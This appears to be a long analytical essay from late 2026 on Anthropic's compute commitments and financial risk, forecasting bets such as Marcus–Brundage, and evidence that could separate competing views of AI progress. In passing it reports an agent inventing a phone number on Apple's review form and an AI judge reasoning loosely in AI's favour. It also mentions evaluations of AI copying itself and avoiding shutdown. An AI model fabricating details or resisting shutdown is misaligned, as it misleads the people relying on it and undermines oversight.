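When Uber capped its employees' use of AI this year, an executive said the spending was getting "harder to justify" because Uber saw no clear link between token use and better features for its customers. Uber had used up a year's Claude Code budget in four months, three times the planned rate. If the cap held Uber to its original budget, Anthropic would lose two thirds of what Uber was spending at that rate. If Uber doubled the budget and then enforced it, Anthropic would lose a third and still earn twice what Uber had planned to spend. A reader who knows only that Uber set a cap can't tell how much revenue Anthropic would lose.

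The number of large customers is broader evidence. Tully reports that 11,900 businesses now each bring Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. A few well-known firms that set limits can't outweigh that twelvefold increase. Still, a customer that cut its spending from $10 million to $1 million would remain in the count, and Dina reports that just two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. That is about $1.1 billion, as much as 11,000 customers would pay at $100,000 each.

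Restraint, price cuts and stronger rival models may all have contributed to the slower growth in the third quarter, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

To keep its business customers, Anthropic has been offering them discounts for multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Kahn reports that by June customers had signed contracts worth about $10.8 billion in future revenue. Anthropic's own unavoidable bills are about 40 times as large.

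### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Press reports in the autumn of 2026 gave very different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments:

| Date of report or filing | Total | What it includes | Part Anthropic can't avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | $518 billion | Six partners, from a draft prospectus | about 80%, or $414 billion |
| 27 October | $630 billion | Seven contracts in the first public filing | about 70%, or $441 billion |
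| 28 October | roughly $800 billion | The same filing, counted more broadly | not given |
| 2 November | $895 billion | All compute and infrastructure in the amended filing | over $435 billion |
| 10 November | $901 billion | All purchases and leases, mostly for compute | not given |

The $518 billion total seems to include about $161 billion of leases on chip systems linked to Broadcom, since the five largest amounts Dina lists, leases included, add up to $498 billion. Kahn counted $475 billion of cloud services in the October filing, and adding the same leases gives $636 billion, close to Tully's $630 billion. Parekh's $800 billion must include something more, most likely extra Google chips for 2028 to 2031. Sean puts those chips at $125 billion to $150 billion and notes that the November table of obligations leaves them out, so a total above $895 billion could be defended.

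Commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft rose by only $24 billion between the draft and the November filing, a small part of the total increase. The rest came from other suppliers, longer contracts or a wider definition. The first total covered about a decade, whereas the last runs to 2045.

The unavoidable part of the commitments has hardly changed. It was about $414 billion in September, and Zitron puts it at just over $435 billion on the November figures, although reporters may have defined it differently. This amount matters more than the headline total because a large commitment can be cheap to leave. Cape Fear Advisors noted in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that one agreement with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice. Leaving would therefore cost Anthropic about $3.75 billion. The Google and Amazon contracts are much stricter,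 because Anthropic has to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum.

### Why a slowdown could be dangerous

EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the commitments falls due in the 12 months after 30 September. Anthropic's other cash costs were running at roughly $19 billion a year in the third quarter, so it needs about $90 billion of revenue to cover both. At October's pace it would take in $81 billion. Growth of about 2% a month would close the gap, and sales have recently grown several times faster.

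If revenue fell 20% below October's pace and stayed there, Anthropic would take in about $65 billion a year. It would still make a profit of about $8 billion if compute costs stayed at 58 cents per dollar of revenue. If it had to pay the full $70.7 billion compute bill regardless of sales, it would lose $25 billion.

With $132 billion in cash and investments at the end of September and $81 billion from the share sale, Anthropic could easily survive a year like that. But it expects to incur $451.6 billion of the commitments before 31 December 2030. If that includes the first year's bill, the rest averages $117 billion a year. If revenue stayed at $65 billion, the company would then lose about $71 billion a year and run out of money in less than three years. This scenario is harsher than the contracts require, because Anthropic could cancel some of them, but it shows why a lab with healthy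 margins can still fail.

Committing to too little compute is also risky. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a lab that runs short of capacity will lose customers to its competitors. He said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, so it expects to do better about nine times in ten. Anthropic had to rent $5 billion of compute at short notice, which suggests that it did plan cautiously. But the Bank for International Settlements, which *Portents Of Doom* quotes, warns that shortages push firms into long contracts that leave them more exposed if demand is lower than expected.

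### Who would lose the money

Anthropic's shareholders, including those who bought in November, would bear the first losses, because their money would be spent on computers the company didn't need. If the money ran out, Anthropic couldn't honour its contract with the cloud companies. They would lose the expected revenue and much of the value of their stakes in the lab, and they would have to find new customers for the computers when demand was weak. *Portents Of Doom* estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic owe about half of the $2.1 trillion of future revenue that four big cloud companies have under contract.

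The cloud companies would still have to pay their own landlords and suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the Federal Reserve's $3 trillion estimate of off-balance-sheet commitments from the filings of seven large technology companies. It found $1.14 trillion of leases that haven't started, $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts, and only $115 billion of guarantees for other companies. Most of the risk in that total therefore falls on the seven companies' shareholders, at least while the companies stay solvent.

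A data-centre owner is fairly safe with Microsoft as a tenant but much less safe with an AI lab. Suppose a campus costs $1 billion, of which the owner puts in $200 million, junior lenders $200 million and senior lenders $600 million. The senior lenders have first claim on the proceeds if the campus is sold. If the tenant fails and the campus sells for $700 million, the owner loses everything, the junior lenders lose half their money and the senior lenders lose nothing. If it sells for $500 million, the junior lenders also lose everything and the senior lenders lose $100 million. The computing equipment, which Van Nieuwerburgh puts at about two thirds of a campus's cost, may lose its value long before the building does.

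A guarantee moves the lender's loss to the guarantor. One company bought Google chips with about $35 billion of borrowed money and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of that debt, so if Anthropic stopped paying, much of the loss could fall on Broadcom's shareholders. Some of these losses will also depend on the courts, and Quinn Emanuel's *AI data center financing and litigation risks* already has a section on lawsuits over compute contracts that customers must pay for whether or not they use the capacity.

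Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds hold the riskier parts of the developers' debt. People who have never bought an AI share may therefore hold some of that risk through a life insurance policy or a bond fund. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure, but this includes lending to very profitable technology companies and to utilities, so it is not an estimate of their losses. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that such opaque financing can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

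## Bets, joint predictions and other tests of a disagreement

People who disagree about these financial risks, or about how fast AI will improve, could argue for years without learning who is right. Some have therefore tried to agree in advance on what would prove them wrong, by publishing joint predictions, betting money, or debating each other for weeks under an organiser's rules. Each method needs a resolution criterion, a rule written in advance that decides whether a prediction came true. If the rule is badly chosen, one side can win the bet while the original disagreement remains unresolved.

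### What both sides predicted

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree sharply with the AI 2027 team about the next decade, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has a section on why it's hard to find a middle ground between them. In July 2025, Kapoor and AI 2027 co-author Thomas Larsen attended a workshop at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Over two days, they and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for near-term questions on which the participants strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none.

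A person can expect human-level AI to come late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that such a person may think benchmarks are a poor guide to real ability. If both sides give an event the same probability, its occurrence doesn't favor either side.

Carlini drafted a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the two teams published in Asterisk in November 2025. It makes 11 points, six of them about safety and policy. Several of its predictions depend on "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans in virtually every task.

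| Shared prediction | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI may saturate all the capability benchmarks in three 2025 technical reports by 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | Open |
| Before strong AGI, AI will speed up research, but not dramatically | Doubtful |
| Before strong AGI, AI won't be able to work alone for long periods | Doubtful |
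| People will still do most jobs in early 2029 | Open |
| AI won't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029 | Probably mistaken |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Open, but perhaps no longer shared |

In the essay, a benchmark is saturated when AI matches human experts under the benchmark's rules, so a model doesn't need a perfect score. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, human experts would fail the faulty tests too. But the prediction covers every benchmark in the three reports, so a single unsaturated one would make it false.

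The prediction about science has fared worst. AI produced mathematical proofs in autumn 2026 that were certainly new, and it won't lose that ability by 2029. A defender could reply that mathematics isn't science, or that the AI didn't work independently. The mathematician Levent Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges*, saw "troubling questions" about how OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The essay doesn't define "independently", so these replies can't be ruled out, but they seem strained after so many results in one season.

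Research speed raises a similar problem. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, yet few people think strong AGI has arrived. It is unclear whether a doubling counts as "dramatic".

The flight prediction is safe for a different reason. The essay says that none of its authors would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't do the job reliably, and almost no outcome could prove that false. Reliability also takes many trials to test. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 100 bookings, a tester would need about 299 successful bookings in a row, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%.

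The AI 2027 authors, whose median forecasts at the time were 2030, 2033 and 2035, agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not come before 2029. The team now gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, so the date of strong AGI may have become the near-term disagreement that the workshop participants couldn't find.

### The promised metrics

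The two teams also wrote that they were working together on metrics to show which future was coming. They don't appear to have published any by December 2026. The nearest substitute is CRUX, a project of 17 researchers introduced in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues. Its members hold a range of views about AI's future and include Kapoor and Narayanan, but none of the AI 2027 authors.

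CRUX gives agents long, messy real-world tasks and studies in detail what they do. In the first experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing and submitting it. The agent lost track of the correct login details and invented a phone number for Apple's review form. A person had to step in for one of these errors.

The next experiment came closer to the main dispute. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished AI papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference. The overall scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

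The agents did all the engineering without help, and the human researchers found the agents' initial ideas reasonable. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, and when the ideas failed, they added caveats instead of starting again. One agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and never changed course in the 110 hours it had left. A repeat of one experiment, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

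This result slightly favours the gradual-adoption view. The sample was only two papers, and the team couldn't properly test Anthropic's strongest available model because the company had restricted its abilities in AI research. Newer models have also come out since. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that automating AI research may not require the open-ended skills they tested. If the AI 2027 team believes that, more failures of this kind needn't change its forecast. Two thirds of the people the project surveyed also said that the scaffold might be to blame for a failed run. Because the losing side can easily explain the result in these ways, the test has little power to persuade it.

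The survey did reveal some mistaken expectations. Seven of 11 respondents expected the agents to cherry-pick results, but the logs showed that the agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them.

### Why one answer rarely closes the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute had tried something similar in 2023 with people whose views were much further apart. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for about eight weeks of reading and debate. At the end, the typical worried participant still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the typical sceptic at about 0.1%.

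The participants also looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. The best question was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' estimates implied that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between them.

Simple arithmetic explains some of this. A consistent forecaster's present probability p must equal the average of the probabilities she would hold after each possible answer:

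p = q × p_yes + (1 − q) × p_no

Here q is the chance she gives to a "yes". Suppose a sceptic gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance and "yes" a 10% chance. A "yes" can then raise her estimate of catastrophe to at most 1%, even if a "no" would convince her that catastrophe is impossible. A "yes" could raise her estimate to 20% only if she gave "yes" a chance of 0.5% or less. A worried person who gives catastrophe a 20% chance and "yes" a 10% chance can't fall below 11% after a "no".

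So a single near-term surprise that would convert a sceptic must be something she considers very unlikely, and it usually won't happen. The worried participants were in a similar position. This doesn't make either side unreasonable, but it means large gaps in opinion usually close through many results, if at all.

### Marcus, Brundage and Musk

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, divide the tasks into three levels:

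- *Ordinary adults:* follow a new film; follow a new novel; write an accurate, engaging obituary; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
- *Experts:* write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- *The best people in the world:* write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

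Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000. At those stakes Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000 / 22,000, or 91%. The bet is therefore evidence of Brundage's confidence but little evidence of Marcus's, since anyone who put Brundage's chance below 91% should have taken Marcus's side. Both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charity. Early in the bet, Metaculus forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance on the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

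The bet is still open, and the judges may take months to decide after the deadline. The task of producing computer-checkable proofs looks close to done, but the clarified terms require success on all 20 papers. A system that handles 95% of papers would have only a 36% chance of passing. Progress on games is mixed. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours of play, while agents built specially for the card game *Slay the Spire* failed all 21 attempts at a slightly raised difficulty.

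Marcus is probably still the favourite, because Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the tasks. AI must therefore produce prize-calibre work in at least one of the three creative or scientific categories. The Riemann proof could qualify if the judges accept mathematics as science and count Alpöge's guidance as "little or no human involvement". Even then, if AI couldn't write the prize-calibre books and screenplays, it would have to complete all seven other tasks for Brundage to win.

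The judges have a lot of discretion. They may count a task that nobody has attempted if they think AI could do it with about $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of work. Two reasonable panels could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the bet.

Marcus had earlier tried to bet against Elon Musk's view of AI's future, in Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Musk later guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, and an investor raised the offer on that prediction to $10 million, as Marcus describes in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk doesn't appear to have accepted either bet, and the date passed without such a system. Not accepting is weak evidence that he had private doubts, because even $10 million is trivial to him and he had little to gain from winning.

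### A bet that missed the argument

In May 2025 two members of an online forum bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, agreed that Remmelt would receive $25,000 if it did and pay $5,000 if it didn't. A crash required at least two of these:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
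- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

Remmelt has lost, although the year isn't over. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was about eight times its threshold and Anthropic's more than 11 times, and both companies have earned far more this year. Since neither revenue condition can be met, Nvidia's results can't change the outcome.

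But Remmelt expected investors to pull out by 2029 while customers mostly kept paying. The bet had an earlier deadline and largely measured what customers paid, so he knew he could lose it and still be right. He had suggested criteria based on venture-capital deals and on the labs' fundraising, but Abramovitch worried that unrelated events could trigger them. Remmelt also noted that a lab's managers might refuse to sell shares at a lower price, so a fall in the lab's value could stay hidden. The two settled on revenue because it was public and easy to check.

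Remmelt needed a one-in-six chance of winning the bet to break even on average. He first put his chance at about one in four, but within two weeks he had lowered it to one in eight, which meant an expected loss of $1,250. He may have learned more from defining the criteria than from the result.

Under the same post, Vasco Grilo and David Manheim discussed a bet on whether American unemployment would average more than 8% in 2027. Official statistics will settle that question with almost no room for dispute, but they won't show whether AI was responsible. The person who expected automation could win because of an ordinary recession.

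### When has a bubble popped?

"The AI bubble has popped" sounds like something everyone would notice. But several plausible rules disagree even about the same few weeks of 2026:

| Rule | Has it popped? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's shares are 20% below their first trade on 24 November | Yes (down 26%) |
| Anthropic's shares are 20% below their first day's close on 24 November | No (down 15%) |
| Anthropic's shares are 20% below their first trade on 4 December | No (down 18%) |
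| The labs' revenue falls below the thresholds in Remmelt's bet | No |
| The largest technology companies cut their yearly capital expenditure | No (it is roughly doubling) |

The first three rows use one company, one threshold and prices less than three weeks apart. A better rule would follow a group of companies and require the fall to last, say, six months. That would avoid most false alarms, but nobody could declare that the bubble had popped until six months after it did.

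Rules based on revenue have the opposite weakness. Amazon's sales kept growing through the crash of 2000 to 2002 while its shares lost more than 90% of their value, so a test based on its revenue would have missed the dot-com bubble. Rules based on spending would trigger late, because companies have already signed contracts for much of next year's construction.

Sceptics who agree that there is a bubble would also write different rules. IBTimes UK's *'If OpenAI Fails, We'll Have a Massive Correction'* (2026) reports that the investor Steve Eisman sees OpenAI and Anthropic as the weak point and thinks Michael Burry is wrong to focus on how fast chips lose value. Eisman's concern suggests a rule about whether a lab fails, while Burry's suggests one about whether big technology companies have to write down their chips, and either event could happen without the other.

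Burry's forecast was even harder to score at first. *'Big Short' Investor Expects AI Bubble Burst 'Sooner Than Later'* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that he was "moving timelines up" in September and expected shares to tumble next year. The year makes the forecast roughly checkable, but "tumble" could mean a fall of 10% or 60%.

### How tests fail

Predictions can remain vague even after an honest attempt to make them precise. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing each of five others. If those probabilities were well calibrated, AI should do about five of the ten. By mid-August it had clearly done two. Three more were debatable: organising a child's birthday party, making a simple game from one paragraph of instructions, and writing a publishable mathematics paper. AI had found the proofs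 for a paper, but critics said it couldn't explain them well enough to write it. The count was therefore between two and five, depending on how strictly the tasks were judged. Planned Obsolescence concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than it had expected, though organising a wedding for 100 guests was still clearly beyond AI.

More precise rules make a prediction easier to settle. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja asks whether an AI system will be able to enforce the touch-move rule in chess, under which a player who touches a piece must move it. To qualify, the system must miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and give reasonable justifications in more than 90% of ambiguous cases. People could still disagree about what is "reasonable", but they would have much less to disagree about.

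Even without cheating, the choice of tasks can also change whether a threshold has been met. Khoja gave a 90% chance that by the end of March 2027 AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take people eight hours or more, according to METR or another public evaluation. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was above eight hours on its full set of tasks but below eight hours on the private tasks alone. The much higher estimate for Claude Mythos Preview removed most of the doubt in May 2026.

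Marcus and Brundage also changed their terms after publication, specifying the quality of the obituaries and making the mathematics task easier. They did so openly and well before the deadline, which is the right way to change terms. It would be wrong for one side to redefine success after seeing the result, for example if a sceptic decided in 2027 that Nobel-calibre discoveries had never included mathematics.

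Neutral judges are hard to find because the people who know most about a question usually have a stake in it. The researchers who graded CRUX's agents knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. The core team disclosed that some members were known for doubting that self-improvement would soon lead to superintelligence, and it published the expert reviews so that others could challenge the verdict. This openness is a better safeguard than claiming to have no opinion, but a joint panel with the AI 2027 team would have been better still.

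AI judges don't solve this problem. Planned Obsolescence used Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol to help with the scoring, and the two models gave different verdicts on the birthday party. Fable's verdict was that AI had probably organised one somewhere without anyone documenting it. That reasoning could resolve almost any question in AI's favour.

Other questions resolve too late to be of much use. The judges in the Marcus–Brundage bet may not rule until well into 2028, more than three years after the two men agreed the terms. Bernstein and Cummings's claim about AI revenue can't be checked until 2030, and by then companies will have spent most of the $5.7 trillion that the claim is meant to warn investors about.

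## Observations that would separate the rival views

Much of the evidence that arrives before 2030 will fit every view. An observation helps someone choose between two views only if it is more likely under one than the other.

Suppose someone thinks rapid transformation and gradual adoption are equally likely. An event has a 60% chance of happening if the first view is right and a 20% chance if the second is right. If it happens, her odds become

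(1 / 1) × (60% / 20%) = 3 to 1

and her confidence in rapid transformation rises from 50% to 75%. If the event doesn't happen, she has to compare 40% with 80%. Her odds become 1 to 2, and her confidence falls to 33%.

### News that everyone expects

Another saturated benchmark would do little to separate the rival views. In their joint essay in Asterisk, the AI 2027 team and the two defenders of "normal technology" all expected most existing benchmarks to saturate within a few years. If saturation has a 95% chance on one view and a 90% chance on the other, seeing it multiplies the odds in favor of the former by only 1.06. Ten such results would multiply them by about 1.7, even if they were independent. A benchmark that failed to saturate would be more informative, because the chances of that are 5% and 10%, so seeing it would halve the odds.

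The two teams disagree about what a high benchmark score means. AI 2027 treats some tests of research and software work, such as RE-Bench and HCAST, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, whatever the benchmarks show. Watching what happens to research and software work after AI reaches the top scores would therefore be more useful than watching the scores themselves.

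Another record funding round would do little to separate the rival views. People who expect rapid transformation think investors will pay for it, and people who see a bubble expect record sums until it bursts. If the first group puts the chance of another record at 80% and the second at 70%, a record multiplies the odds in favor of rapid transformation by only 1.14.

Company demonstrations can look much more informative than they are. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined Google's claim in May that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt. That prompt ran to many thousands of lines. Google didn't release the prompt or the code, and it didn't report how many trial runs came first.

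A success is much weaker evidence if it came from many attempts. Suppose agents succeed at such a project 50% of the time on the optimistic view and 5% of the time on the pessimistic view. If a company announces a single attempt in advance and it succeeds, the odds shift by a factor of 10 toward the optimistic view. If the company makes 50 attempts and publishes a success, the odds barely move, because the chance of at least one success is 92% even on the pessimistic view. Rabanser and colleagues still count the project as further evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

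Measurement errors also weaken a test. If a yes-or-no result is correct only 80% of the time, a reported "yes" for the first event above has a 56% chance on one view and a 32% chance on the other, so the ratio falls from 3 to 1.75. Repeating the measurement helps only if the errors are independent, but Costa found that most of the evidence he audited came from a single METR programme.

### What people have said would change their minds

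Narayanan and Kapoor can make their own view sound impossible to test. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call it "a very weak claim" and say that its core is a causal framework rather than any specific effect of AI. A framework that fits many outcomes is hard to refute, but it also gains little support when one of them occurs. If its defenders spread their probability evenly over four outcomes, and a rival puts 70% on the one that happens, the odds shift by a factor of 2.8 in the rival's favour.

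Narayanan was much more specific in his 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra. Cotra and Narayanan discussed several observations that would shift his view:

- An agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He called this "super convincing", since he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.
- A general personal assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, that could send emails and book flights well enough for people to want to use it.
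- AI companies giving their own systems broad authority, including leading teams, making procurement decisions and moving significant sums of money.
- A real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, that an AI had learned mostly in a lab.

The last of these tests his argument most directly, because he thinks AI must learn such skills through use in real organisations. Failures there would also weaken Cotra's position, since she thought training on games and simulations might transfer to messy work. Neither said how much transfer would be enough.

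METR's findings on Anthropic don't meet the condition about authority. A lab can double its pace while people still make the important decisions, and METR found that people were still doing the most important parts of model training. The condition about organising a wedding is also unmet, since in August Planned Obsolescence still judged that task to be clearly beyond AI.

In the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept a broader condition, which is that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade after 2025. That evidence would be conclusive, but it would come too late to help with forecasting.

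The AI 2027 team has published probabilities that can be compared with a sceptic's. The middle of its range for AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 is 50%, while a sceptic might say 2%. If such a system arrives by then, the odds shift towards the team's view by a factor of 25. If it doesn't, they shift towards the sceptic's view by a factor of only about 2, which should lower confidence in rapid transformation but not settle the dispute.

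Forecasters who write down numbers can at least see when they need to change them. Cotra's January forecast for the best time horizon at the end of 2026 had a low end (20th percentile) of 15 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost reached that by February, and she soon revised her view.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider long timelines if AI either completes multiweek software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research. The first may happen soon, at least for software that a program can check, since the best models can already finish about a week's work of that kind. But holders of several views now expect it, so it won't separate those views well.

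The second trigger is a share of a total that changes over time. Cotra described a similar problem with a proposal to track the share of live software issues that AI resolves. Once AI can handle one kind of issue, people give it every issue of that kind, so the issues left on the list are the ones AI can't resolve. Sarma and colleagues add that labs may need more automation just to keep their current pace, so the share automated could pass 50% without any acceleration.

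Bernstein and Cummings haven't said what result would make them abandon the word "bubble", but their argument implies that their objection about timing fails if AI revenue stays on course for $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year by 2030. They call such estimates speculative because the estimates depend on judgements about discount rates, depreciation and taxes, so a narrow miss wouldn't prove much either way.

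### Eight observations to watch

An asterisk in the table marks an expectation that defenders of the view have published. The other entries are inferences from their arguments, and the dates are estimates of when enough data could exist.

| Observation | Data source | Possible date | If rapid transformation is right | If gradual adoption is right | If overinvestment is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
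| Success on month-long projects that experts must judge | METR and CRUX | End of 2027 | Common | Rare | No prediction |
| At least 95% reliability on everyday computer tasks | Independent repeated trials | End of 2030 | Plausible by then* | Much later* | No prediction |
| Speed of AI research, measured by outsiders | METR's assessments of labs | End of 2027 | Dramatic rise once AI automates research* | Faster, but not dramatically* | No prediction |
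| Randomised productivity trials without selection bias | Trials with fixed tasks in many occupations | End of 2027 | Gains grow quickly, even on open-ended work | Large gains on some tasks, small ones on whole jobs | Gains of any size |
| Growth in recognised revenue through 2027 | Accounts of labs and hyperscalers | March 2028 | At least doubles each year | Strong but slowing | Too slow to repay the spending* |
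| Cash flow after capital expenditure | Hyperscalers' annual reports | Early 2029 | Low while building continues | Recovers as building slows | Stays low after building slows |
| Rental prices of older chips | Cloud price lists | End of 2028 | Hold up because compute is scarce | Fall steadily | Fall sharply because of a glut |
| Contract renewals at unsubsidised prices | Labs' filings, if they disclose renewals | 2028 | Most customers renew and buy more | Most renew, for selected uses | Many cut back or switch to cheaper models* |

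The overinvestment view leads to no prediction for the first three rows because it is about repayment rather than the speed of change. A person can combine it with either of the other views, so it's better to estimate the odds for repayment and for the speed of change separately.

The first row concerns a doubt raised in early 2025, when the essay *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* observed that OpenAI's o1 and o3 seemed little better than earlier models at problems without clear-cut answers. On METR's judgement tasks in November 2026, models showed some improvement but produced no design that METR's staff found useful. For a fair test, the organisers would have to set the tasks and the passing grade before anyone sees the results.

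Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the evidence needed to separate the views already exists. He compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, he puts the best models' benchmark-based horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes on the two companies' real work. The gaps are still 33-fold and 41-fold when he matches the models.

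Those ratios are strong evidence that benchmark horizons exaggerate what agents can do at work, but weaker evidence about how fast agents are improving. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. But OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, so the odds of success nearly tripled. Under METR's formula with a slope between 0.5 and 1, that means the horizon doubled every 2.3 to 4.6 months, about as fast as METR's trend. The task mix may have changed, and an 80% horizon needn't grow as fast as a 50% one, but OpenAI's data don't clearly show slow progress.

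Naam considers the objection that some of the assigned tasks may be impossible. If 15% of them are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it can never reach 95%. A reliability test therefore needs tasks that people have shown they can do. Mistakes must also do little enough harm to be worth counting one by one, since an agent with a 95% success rate still gets one flight in 20 wrong.

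For research speed, the teams would have to replace "dramatically" with a number. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, so whether a speed-up met a threshold of two or three could depend on the method used. A sustained fourfold speed-up would be much harder to explain away. Outsiders would also need to see the evidence. METR said that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

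The fourth row has become easier to fill. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants tried to make the same program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active human work. The Fable group reached the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

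This design solves two problems that spoiled METR's earlier trial. Participants can't hold back the tasks that suit AI best, and nobody has to work without AI. But the pilot compares a newer model with an older one, so it doesn't measure the total benefit of AI. Its single task is also scored by running time, an unusually clear measure, so the results are a poor guide to open-ended work. Similar trials in law, accounting or management would separate the views better, because people who expect gradual adoption already accept large gains where results are easy to measure.

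### Reading the financial results

Revenue growth can separate the rival views only if both sides agree on a starting point, because Bernstein and Cummings's estimates imply present AI revenue of either about $500 billion a year or about $180 billion. To reach $2.4 trillion by 2030, the low end of what they think companies need, revenue has to grow by about 48% a year from $500 billion or about 91% a year from $180 billion. Growth of 70% in 2027 would exceed the first rate but fall short of the second. A bet on 2027 revenue should name the companies and exclude money that the labs pass on to their suppliers.

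Companies can have weak cash flow while they are still building, even if their investments are good. Suppose every $100 invested brings in $30 a year for six years, starting the year after it is spent. The annual return is about 20%, which would please most investors. Yet a company that invests $100, $200, $400 and $800 in successive years pays out $590 more than it receives in the fourth year. If it then stops building, it receives $450 in the fifth. We could therefore learn little about the investments from poor cash flow in 2027, but poor cash flow two years after spending levelled off would be serious evidence against them.

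Rents for old chips can fall because newer chips are better value or because there is a glut. If a new chip does the same work for a third of the price, the old chip's rent has to fall even when demand is strong. A glut is more likely if rents for both fall and many machines stand idle. Rental prices for the H100 should therefore appear beside the price of the same amount of work on the newest chip.

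Renewals may be the best evidence of usefulness, because a customer who has used the product knows more about it than one who is trying it out. They're also the hardest to observe. A lab can keep a customer by cutting the price, and the renewed contract could be worth a tenth of the old one. The useful figure is the amount that last year's customers spend this year, after discounts, alongside the cost of serving them. Customers that also supply the lab or own part of it should be counted separately.

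### Results that settle one question and leave the other open

If independent judges accepted 95% of an agent's month-long projects in law, engineering and research by 2028, that would convince almost any sceptic of the capability claim. Investors might still not get their money back, because competition could keep prices close to costs. Strong results on the first four rows could even hurt existing investors if better algorithms let newcomers match the leaders with much less compute.

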